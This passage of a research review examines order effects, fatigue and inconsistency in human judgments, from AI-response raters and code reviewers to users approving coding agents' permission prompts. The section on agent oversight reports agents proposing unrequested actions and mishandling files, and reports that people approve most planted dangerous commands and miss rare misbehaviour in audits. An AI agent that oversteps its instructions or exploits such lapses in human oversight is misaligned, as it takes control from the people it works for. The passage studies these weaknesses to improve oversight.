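Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgments people form when asked, from whatever is on their mind. One rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four pairs looked like careless mistakes, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

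All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, fell into the non-attitude group. Ghafouri and colleagues take this strong association as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they used content type to help assign each pair's category, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

The study measured something like occasion noise but did not identify the cause. It did not test whether scores fell as a session went on or depended on the previous item, so its results don't show that fatigue or order changed anyone's score.

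### Leaving out the least consistent raters

The 18.6% and 13-point results depend on a different measure of consistency. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues used AI models to sort the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy. They then calculated, for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance in a random set of that rater's scores

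A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across random requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But a rater can also get a high ratio by judging well. Suppose that two people rate many requests of four kinds:

| Request | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about children | 90 | 10 |
| Harmful, about children | 90 | 90 |
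| Harmless, about money | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful, about money | 10 | 90 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0 | about 1 |

A rater who reacts only to the topic appears perfectly consistent, while a rater who distinguishes harmful from harmless requests every time appears to have no stable preferences. This is a serious problem in a dataset that deliberately includes requests at every level of harm.

It could also explain why raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average (a correlation of −.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. But a rater who gives high scores only to clearly dangerous requests will also have a low average and a wide spread within each theme, and the cause would be a high decision threshold rather than instability.

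The effect is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The 13 points (13.19 before rounding) are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. The average for all raters lies midway between the halves, so leaving out the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the dividing line. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when the five came from the more consistent half of raters instead of from all raters, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Leaving out the less consistent half therefore reversed 11.3% of verdicts. The published figure of 18.6% seems to add the two counts (28 of 150).

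Even the 11.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would change if the researchers left out a random half. Many of the requests were borderline by design, so a small change in the average could move them past 50.

### Replies to objections

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that the raters weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases sensibly. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 participants for failing any of three checks. The rest gave obviously harmful requests an average rating of 92 and obviously harmless ones 7. This rules out people who clicked at random throughout, but not lapses, because someone who drifts off for ten requests in a session of more than 150 will probably still pass all three checks.

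Ghafouri and colleagues argue that neither averaging many ratings nor using a better statistical model would fix these errors. They say a model with extra noise terms would still treat a non-attitude as weak evidence of a preference, when it is no evidence at all. They also say the errors lean towards permissive judgments, and they are right that averaging does not remove a bias that raters share. But their evidence for this bias is the link between inconsistency ratios and harm scores, which may have another cause.

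Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers still use human preferences for safety training, personalisation and evaluation, but accept that human ratings may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

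### Order effects among crowd workers

Data labelling normally uses a random order, as Pei noted, but this doesn't solve the problem of sequence effects if everyone gets the same order. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) describes what was normal practice for online crowd work at the time. The researcher shuffled the items once, divided them into batches, and had several workers label each batch in the same order.

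Mathur and colleagues tested whether a worker's previous label predicted the next one in several well-known datasets. In simplified form, they estimated:

current label = β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + a constant

If workers judge each item on its merits, β₁ should be zero. For yes-or-no labels, they also controlled for how often the worker chose each label, leaving out the current item to avoid the false reversals that short series can create.

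In yes-or-no tasks, workers tended to switch from the label they had just used. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, the odds of a given label were about 17% lower if they had used it on the previous item. When they judged which of two events came first, the odds were about 40% lower. These figures exclude workers who gave every item in a batch the same label, and neither effect was significant when those workers were included. Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires also tended to switch, and the gambler's fallacy and contrast effects are possible explanations in all these cases.

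When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, their scores instead moved towards the previous score, as they did for the professional essay raters in Attali's study. Mathur and colleagues divided batches of 100 sentences into thirds. The table shows how much a score rose, in standard deviations, when the previous score was one standard deviation higher:

| Place in batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
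|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

Among workers who passed the quality checks, the influence of the previous answer shrank by two-thirds or more, which suggests they were learning to use the scale. If tired workers rely more on their last answer, fatigue should have made this influence grow. Fatigue could still have affected their accuracy in ways this measure misses.

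The effect is small for good workers, but adding more workers does little to remove it when they all see the translations in the same order. Translations that followed a highly scored one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in quality. Each translation always came after the same neighbour, so if better translations happened to follow good ones, adding workers would not remove that difference.

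In a third kind of task, rating the emotions in news headlines, the previous score had no significant effect once Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who agreed poorly with experts. Workers rated several other emotions between scores for the same emotion, which may have weakened any effect.

Later work describes another kind of order effect, from the order of the questions about a tweet rather than the tweet's place in the queue. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a study in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language. In a version with the order of the questions switched, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%.

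According to *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), Beck and colleagues (2024) reported that the order of items can also affect labels for hate speech and offensive language. In the Estonian project, people scored how subjective texts were, and each person saw the texts in a separate random order. One annotator noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower scores. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of what happened with the translations, but it is one person's impression.

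### Time on task

There is little direct evidence on fatigue among people who label data, even in the newest work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) used timestamps to follow three annotators through seven batches of texts and looked for "autopilot" behaviour, in which someone repeats a label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two of the annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches.

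A change in the texts could produce both trends. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 texts long. If the shares become 60%, 25% and 15%, the average rises to 1.8, even if annotators still judge every text carefully. Agreement would fall too, because the study measured it with kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 80% of texts have a kappa of 0.70 with equal shares and 0.64 with the uneven ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give annotators the same texts at different points in the project.

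Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, gives hourly figures for the effect of fatigue, but they are weak evidence. Fifteen professional annotators compared pairs of AI responses, five using each of three methods. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators picked the better response, and by 0.03 an hour with Du's own method, which uses sliders for support and opposition. Du does not define quality or give a margin of error. If quality is measured from 0 to 1, a fall of 0.08 an hour would add up to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, leaving little quality by the end. With only five people per method, the differences in results could also come from differences between the annotators.

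Some research assumes fatigue instead of measuring it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and tiredness. The annotators are simulated, and the program makes them more tired after a set number of labels, so the results can't show whether real annotators tire this way. None of these studies randomly assigned people to short and long sessions.

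### What the datasets record

To study order and fatigue in existing ratings, researchers need to know who gave each rating, when, and in what position. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the more widely used datasets for training from human feedback lack the repeated items or timing information that their checks need. Kirk and colleagues point out that many also lack rater IDs, so researchers can't compare a person's early and late judgments.

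PRISM and PluriHarms are better in this respect, but neither is complete:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Anonymous ID, linked to a survey | Ratings linked to the rater's traits |
| Time | End time and length of each conversation | Not among the data the paper lists |
| Position in the session | Can be worked out from the end times | Random for each rater, but not among the data the paper lists |
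| Position on the screen | Not recorded | One request at a time, so not relevant |

With PRISM, a researcher could compare each person's first conversation with their sixth, but this would not isolate the effect of fatigue, because participants chose their own topics and could leave the controversial ones until last. The data also can't be used to test whether people favour the answer at the top or on the left, because the response numbers do not match the positions on the screen. PluriHarms is better suited to studying order effects, because the requests appeared in random order. If Li and colleagues released the order in which each person saw the requests, others could test for a drift in harm ratings without adjusting for the mix of cases.

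### Raters' working conditions

The PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took an average of 70 minutes. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to limit fatigue. The PluriHarms raters earned $15 an hour. They answered 60 questions about themselves, took a two-minute break and then rated the requests, including some about child grooming, self-injury and cruelty to animals. The median time for the whole task was 65 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute for each request.

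Both studies had ethics approval and involved about an hour of work, much less than a full day of commercial labelling. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who rate distressing material all day, or who have to meet a quota or a time limit for each item. Du's professionals had a workload closer to a commercial labeller's. If each of them labelled all 3,000 examples, at about 45 seconds per choice, they would each have worked for about 38 hours.

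## Reviewers of code and of AI agents' actions

People who check work often give a yes or a no instead of a score. A programmer approves or rejects a colleague's change to a program, and the user of an AI agent allows or blocks a command before the agent runs it. AI now writes much of the code programmers review, but the best experiment on order effects in code review dates from 2022, before this was common.

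### File position in code review

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program and comments on anything that looks wrong. A pull request often covers several files. GitHub, a popular site for hosting code, lists them alphabetically by default, much as Canvas lists students.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that files shown later in a code review got fewer comments (a rank correlation of −0.20). They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one human review comment. The link remained after they adjusted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The Shape of Code blog reanalysed their data in *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) and estimated a drop of about 16% per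 file, so the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs, and alphabetical order isn't random. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, which the participants didn't know. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions, which differed only in which of the two faulty files came first. The intervals below follow from the published counts:

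| Bug | Found in first file | Found in last file | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 25 (6 to 43) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 9 (−10 to 28) |

The corner-case bug denied some customers a discount that the documentation promised. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when it was in the last file. The other bug was a missing "break" instruction that led to a wrong shipping cost. Its position had no significant effect on whether participants found it. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for bugs that take more effort to find, since a reviewer can spot a missing break without understanding the code. But the two effects don't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that position affects only one kind of bug.

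Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. They may have been tired by the end or felt they had done enough. Most didn't notice the effect of file position, with 73% saying it had not influenced whether they found the corner-case bug.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (*Does Order Matter?*, 2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed the file fixed a bug in it. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th, but the overall effect was tiny (d = 0.044).

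This doesn't contradict the experiment, because the measure is crude. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes, and this method counted a missed bug in more than half of all files. Many of these were probably ordinary follow-up work, which would hide much of any real effect. The comparison also suffers from selective dropout, since only very large pull requests have a 30th file. The rate of missed bugs also rose with the size of the pull request, from 35% for those with ten files to over 59% for those with 20 or more.

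### Human review as AI writes more code

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human review in 2,135 public code collections from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. Pull requests that used AI were also less likely to get any human review, by a median of 8 percentage points.

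The paper treats the decline in comments per thousand lines as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention, but it could have other causes. If the typical change grows from 200 lines to 500, a reviewer who leaves two comments on every pull request will go from 10 comments per thousand lines to 4. Comments would also become rarer if the code improved or if automated tools caught the obvious mistakes first. Counting the bugs that reviewers miss would be a better test of their attention.

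### How often people approve agents' requests

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on the user's computer. In their more cautious settings, they stop and ask before doing anything risky. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

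These rates cover only the prompts that still appear. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users more often let an AI agent run without approving its actions, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Another summary of the study, jc-aiwiki, says that this share rises to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, describes trust building gradually but adds that some users may be changing the default settings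 to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on risk, trust, time and fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The paper attributes automatic approval to decision fatigue, but a user facing hundreds of prompts may deliberately turn it on to save time. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because they leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong.

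### Experiments with planted requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, which the company was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

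Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence that people approve dangerous requests more often later in a session, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the command was swapped in after a certain time, testers who clicked through quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the late group would contain more careless people. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers at each stage.

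The published figures don't show whether the testers became worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just more reluctant to refuse anything. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts early in the session, as Claude Code users do overall. If that rate later fell to about 0.5%, a change in their threshold for refusing would explain the result by itself. If it stayed at 3%, d′, which measures the ability to tell the prompts apart, fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, close to guessing. The testers also had little reason to worry about the computer, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

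People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of these seven and 94% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per decision.

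Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and possibly useful, but only seven let it announce their trip publicly.

People who saw fewer prompts weren't more careful. Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. They mostly chose "ask me", and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group isn't fully comparable, because participants who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it, and Yan recruited some of the group later without random assignment. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually.

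In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug. Participants readily noticed bugs that caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the bug and remained confident. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that visible failures are important in prompting people to check properly.

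Yan presented the actions in two orders but did not analyse the effect of position. No published study appears to have randomly varied how many requests a person had already approved, or how long they had been working, and then measured whether they caught a bad request.

### Three explanations of a high approval rate

Most requests may be harmless, in which case a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. Evidence for this comes from OpenAI, where a separate AI agent reviews Codex's requests (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). This reviewer approved about 99% of real requests but refused 90% of the overreaching actions in a set of artificial test cases. The real requests apparently came from a sample that users had already approved, so the 99% may be slightly too high.

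Reviewers may also have stopped looking at what they approve, as Anthropic suggests. The result with planted commands supports this. The contrast with rejected plans is weaker evidence, because users can reject a plan when they prefer a different approach but have little to disagree with in a routine command.

Reviewers may instead have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions among experienced users fits this, but users also interrupt to add information or change their minds. Watching can't prevent harm from a command that deletes files in less than a second.

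The approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous. One reviewer refuses all of these and 2% of the rest, while another refuses 3% of requests at random. Both approve about 97%, but the first stops every dangerous request and the second stops 3% of them. Other data would tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Dangerous requests refused | Time on unusual requests | Dangerous actions interrupted |
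|---|---|---|---|
| Most requests are harmless | Most | Longer than on routine ones | Few reach this stage |
| Reviewers have stopped looking | Few | Same as on routine ones | Few |
| Reviewers watch and interrupt | Few | Same as on routine ones | Most, if there is time |

The explanations can also be true together. If nearly all requests are harmless, people have little reason to keep reading them. Anthropic's experiment measured only the first column. The dangerous command never ran, so the testers had no chance to notice its effects and step in.

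### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Like mammograms, the pictures stayed in view until people answered.

In the model that the mammogram researchers used, the low-prevalence effect occurs because people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may also direct less attention towards things that look like a target. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

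Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses. People get used to answering "no" quickly, and they miss far fewer targets if they can correct their last answer. But Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. With AI agents, a user who approves a command too quickly can correct the mistake only if the action is reversible.

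The effect may be larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-security game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which could explain part of the gap. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

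### Audits in which misbehaviour is rare

An auditor who reads thousands of an agent's actions to find a few bad ones faces a similar problem. Yan's participants refused 60% of the unrequested actions when these made up 39% of the total, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands when each session contained only one. The prevalence effect would produce such a difference, but the two experiments also used different people, tasks and requests. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varied only how often an agent misbehaves.

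The visual experiments may not apply directly, because an auditor reads text and often has to decide whether an action counts as misbehaviour at all. In such judgments, people can widen a category as clear examples become scarce. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this tendency with missing rare targets. An auditor who rarely sees serious misbehaviour might therefore overlook a single bad command in a long log, but start to flag minor faults when judging whole responses.

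Missed cases make a clean audit less reassuring. If an auditor reads *n* actions and finds no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is approximately:

3 ÷ (*n* × share of bad actions that the auditor catches)

For 1,000 actions, the limit is 0.3% if the auditor catches everything. It rises to 0.43% if the auditor catches 70%, as people did with the rarest tools in 2005, and to 2.2% if the auditor catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

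Automated filters change how common dangerous actions are among those a person reviews. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which would need the user's approval under the manual setting. With the automated reviewer, the user gets only three requests, all for actions the reviewer has refused. Dangerous actions should be much more common among those three than among the 720, which should make them easier to catch. But the user cannot catch a dangerous action that the automated reviewer wrongly approves.

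## How reliably the studies detect an irrelevant influence

Sample size is a poor guide to which of these findings held up. A study of 206,924 cases linked heat to asylum denials, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after Holger Spamann corrected the weather data. The code-review experiment had only 106 participants, but its comparison was fair because the researchers planted the bugs and randomly chose which bug came first.

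| Case | What set the order or exposure | Sample | Effect | Right answer known? | Plan fixed before analysis? | How it stands now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole boards | Lawyers' arrival (disputed) | 1,112 rulings | Approvals from 65% to almost 0 | No | None known | About half as large in newer data from the same setting |
| Bail hearings, US city | Mostly time of arrest | 96,318 hearings | Releases down 6 points before meals | No | None known | Small, with no clear recovery after lunch |
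| Arkansas traffic courts | Clerks' processing order | About 14,700 charges | Dismissals down about 12 points | No | None known | No repeat on new data |
| Ramadan fasting | Calendar and latitude | About 378,000 cases | Muslim judges' acquittals up 4–7 points per hour | Partly, from appeals | None known | Same result from the same data |
| Asylum: previous ruling | Order of arrival | 150,357 rulings | Grants down 0.5–3.3 points after a grant | No | None known | No published reanalysis |
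| Asylum: temperature | Weather | 206,924 cases | Grants down 1.1 points per 10°F | No | None known | Absent in data for 1990–2019 |
| Scottish nurses | Time since last break | About 4,000 calls | Odds of referral up 5.5% per call | No | None known | Probably smaller in Sweden, if present |
| Swedish nurses | Overlapping shifts; breaks | 9,648 and 4,940 calls | Urgency: d = 0.05 and −0.04 | No | Yes | Stands, but a small effect is possible |
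| Mammograms: reversed order | Random | 1,194,147 women | Cancers detected up 0.01 points | Yes | Yes | Stands |
| Mammograms: long sessions | Readers' choice of session length | 1,069,566 women | Recalls from 4.7% to 3.2% | Yes | None known | Similar fall in Norway |
| University grading | Often alphabetical | About 10 million marks | Marks down 0.21 standard deviations by places 51–60 | No | None known | No large independent repeat |
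| Raters of AI responses | Random, but position not analysed | 281 comparisons of equivalent requests | 29% more than 15 points apart | No | None known | Shows inconsistency, not its cause |
| Code reviewers | Random | 106 people | Two bugs found less often in last file, by 25 and 9 points | Yes | None known | Tiny effect on a cruder measure |
| Testers of a coding agent | Not stated | 1,053 people | Refusals from 17% to 5% | Yes | None known | No repeat yet |

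In most of these cases nobody knows the right answer, but later events sometimes provide a partial check. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, report that the extra acquittals did not lead to more reoffending, which is some evidence that the judges were not simply making more mistakes.

### Four claims with separate records

A judgment may depend on the previous case, the current case's position in the queue, how long the person has been working, or an event outside the workplace, and evidence for one of these influences is not evidence for the others.

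Studies have found effects of the previous case in several kinds of work, but in both directions. Asylum judges and umpires tended to switch from their last answer, while essay raters and crowd workers scoring translations moved towards it. The best evidence on position comes from the code-review experiment, which found a clear effect for one of the two bugs. Results for time on task are mixed. Mammogram readers recalled fewer women as a session went on, while Swedish nurses at the end of a shift rated calls much as fresh nurses did. For outside events, later data did not show the reported effects of heat on asylum rulings or of the clock change on prison sentences, and nobody has tested the Ramadan result on new data.

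Position and time on task are hard to separate because they increase together. Andersson and colleagues decided against using call order to measure the Swedish nurses' fatigue because call order was also correlated with the time of day.

### What separates the findings that held up

Estimates have tended to shrink as the comparison became fairer. The estimated fall in releases at bail hearings shrank from almost 20 points to about 6 after adjustment for the mix of cases, and the rise in Swedish nurses' urgent ratings nearly vanished when the study compared nurses working at the same time. It therefore matters a great deal whether a case's position in the order was as good as random.

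Statistical controls are only a partial substitute. Glöckner points out that controlling for a factor recorded in rough categories, such as the severity of a crime, may not remove all of its effect. If a court's records capture 70% of the real variation in severity, roughly 30% of any false decline that severity causes will remain after adjustment.

Putting cases in random order is not enough to show that position affects decisions if a decision can also affect a case's position, as may have happened with the parole boards and on Canvas. In the mammogram trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could check for this because software recorded which cases readers had moved.

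Predicting the direction of an effect in advance also makes a result more convincing, because researchers could otherwise cite fatigue to explain either an increase or a decrease. In the protocol for the mammogram trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues predicted that reading in different orders would help screening catch more cancers. It did not, and having made that prediction, they could not present some other change as the one they had expected.

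A large effect can also be a warning sign. Glöckner cites a large psychology replication project in which the original effects were on average twice as large as those in the replications. The parole finding fits this pattern, with a drop of about 65 points in the first dataset and 30 in the second.

The hardest test of a finding is for an independent team to repeat the study on new data, and few of these findings have been tested this way. Reanalysing the original data can reveal coding errors. Wu found none in the Ramadan study, whereas Spamann found several kinds in the temperature study. But reanalysis cannot show whether a correct calculation picked up a chance pattern. Spamann needed the longer run of asylum records to check that.

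The fall in recalls during long mammogram sessions meets these tests best. It appeared whichever end of the list readers started from, its size is plausible, and Backmann and colleagues found a similar fall in Norway. Its main weakness is that the English trial was not designed to look for it.

### How many cases a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will get a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

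Suppose that a study compares equal numbers of early and late cases, and about half the decisions are a yes. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 50% is 0.25, so the difference between two groups of *n* cases has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*). A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for *n* gives:

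cases per group = 2.8² × 0.5 ÷ difference² = 3.92 ÷ difference²

Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes 98 cases per group. Detecting a 6-point difference, like the fall in releases at bail hearings, takes about 1,100. A 2-point difference takes 9,800, because an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many cases.

Studies of rare outcomes need even larger samples. Experts detected cancer in about 0.82% of the women in the English data. A study would need about 180,000 readings in each group to detect a fall of one-tenth in that rate.

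The formula also assumes that every case is independent. Decisions by the same person, or on the same day, tend to be alike, so each adds less information. The usual correction divides the sample by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the cases within a cluster are, from 0 to 1. Andersson and colleagues planned for 150 nurses with 10 calls each, or 1,500 calls, and an ICC of 0.05. Dividing 1,500 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45, gives an effective sample of about 1,000 calls. This estimate is cautious when the same nurses appear in both groups, because each nurse's general tendency then cancels out of the comparison.

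Clustering lowers a study's precision more when all the decisions in a cluster have the same exposure. If a court system issues 1,000 verdicts in a month and their intraclass correlation (ICC) is only 0.01, they count as about 91 independent verdicts in a study of Ramadan. Wu allowed for this by grouping verdicts by month.

A study's total sample can also be much larger than the sample in its main test. The Swedish study included 231,076 calls, but its four main tests used between 2,779 and 9,648 each.

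### Why small studies overstate effects

A small study can get a significant result only if its estimate is large. With 98 cases per group, the standard error is about 7 points, so a difference must be at least 14 points to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, every significant result will be at least seven times too large. The same formula gives the results for other true differences:

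| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80% | 22.5 points | 1.1 |
| 10 points | 29% | 18.5 points | 1.8 |
| 6 points | 13% | 17.6 points | 2.9 |
| 2 points | 6% | 16.9 points | 8.4 |

A significant result from a study of this size will average around 17 to 23 points, whether the true effect is 2 points or 20. The published figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. When the true difference is 2 points, about a fifth of the significant results have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives similar figures from Gelman and Carlin, who found that significant results from a study with 6% power were 9.7 times too large on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time.

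Such low power is common. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the median power of clinical trials is about 13%, so a significant result from a typical trial overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the same problem in comparisons of language models on small test sets.

In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) simulated trials of a treatment with a medium effect (d = 0.5). At 80% power, significant results overestimated the effect by 13% on average. When power was below 30%, fewer than 5% of the significant results with the right sign were within 25% of the true effect.

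An inflated first result can also mislead researchers who try to repeat it. If they size their study for the published effect, it will be too small to detect the real one, and they may wrongly conclude that there is no effect. The Swedish nurse team allowed for this by designing its study to detect an effect half as large as the one some of its members had found among surgeons.

### Flexible definitions of "late", "break" and "worse"

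Researchers who look for fatigue in existing records have to decide what counts as late, how long a break must be, and which change in the decisions would be worse. "Late" can mean the time of day, the time since a break or the number of cases so far. In the mammogram studies alone, a break meant more than an hour in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' early work at one centre, 15 minutes in Norway and 20 minutes in the main English analysis.

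Suppose a team can choose from two definitions of "late", three of "break" and three outcomes, which gives 18 possible analyses. If there is no real effect and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. The true figure would be lower because the analyses share data, but it could still be far above 5%. This can happen without cheating, because a team may try one reasonable definition, see nothing, and conclude that another suits the setting better.

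In Shroff and Vamvourellis' bail study, the estimated effect of lunch depended heavily on how much time before and after it they compared. If tired judges go along with prosecutors, they should agree with them less often after lunch. Agreement fell by 7.1 points when the comparison covered the 15 minutes before and after lunch, by 2.7 points with 30 minutes, and by 0.02 points with 45 minutes. None of these drops was statistically significant. Shroff and Vamvourellis reported all three, but a reader who saw only the first might think a larger study would confirm the theory.

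One remedy is to report every reasonable version of the analysis. In their later mammogram study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis with a break defined as at least 10, 20, 60, 180 or 480 minutes, and recalls fell during sessions under every definition.

Researchers can also fix the definitions before seeing the data, as Andersson and colleagues did. They admitted that their minimum break of 8 minutes was arbitrary and that 7 or 9 would have worked as well. They also fixed their rules for interpreting the results in advance. These rules made it easier to find decision fatigue than to reject it, because strong support in any one of the four main tests would have counted as support for it. In their simulations, each test had at most a 0.2% chance of wrongly showing strong support, so using four tests added little risk of a false positive.

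### Publication bias

If journals prefer significant results, or researchers don't write up the rest, the published studies will overstate an effect even if each was conducted honestly. Researchers usually check for this by comparing small and large studies of the same effect. Results from small studies vary more, so some should show very little effect. If nearly all the small studies report large effects, others probably went unpublished.

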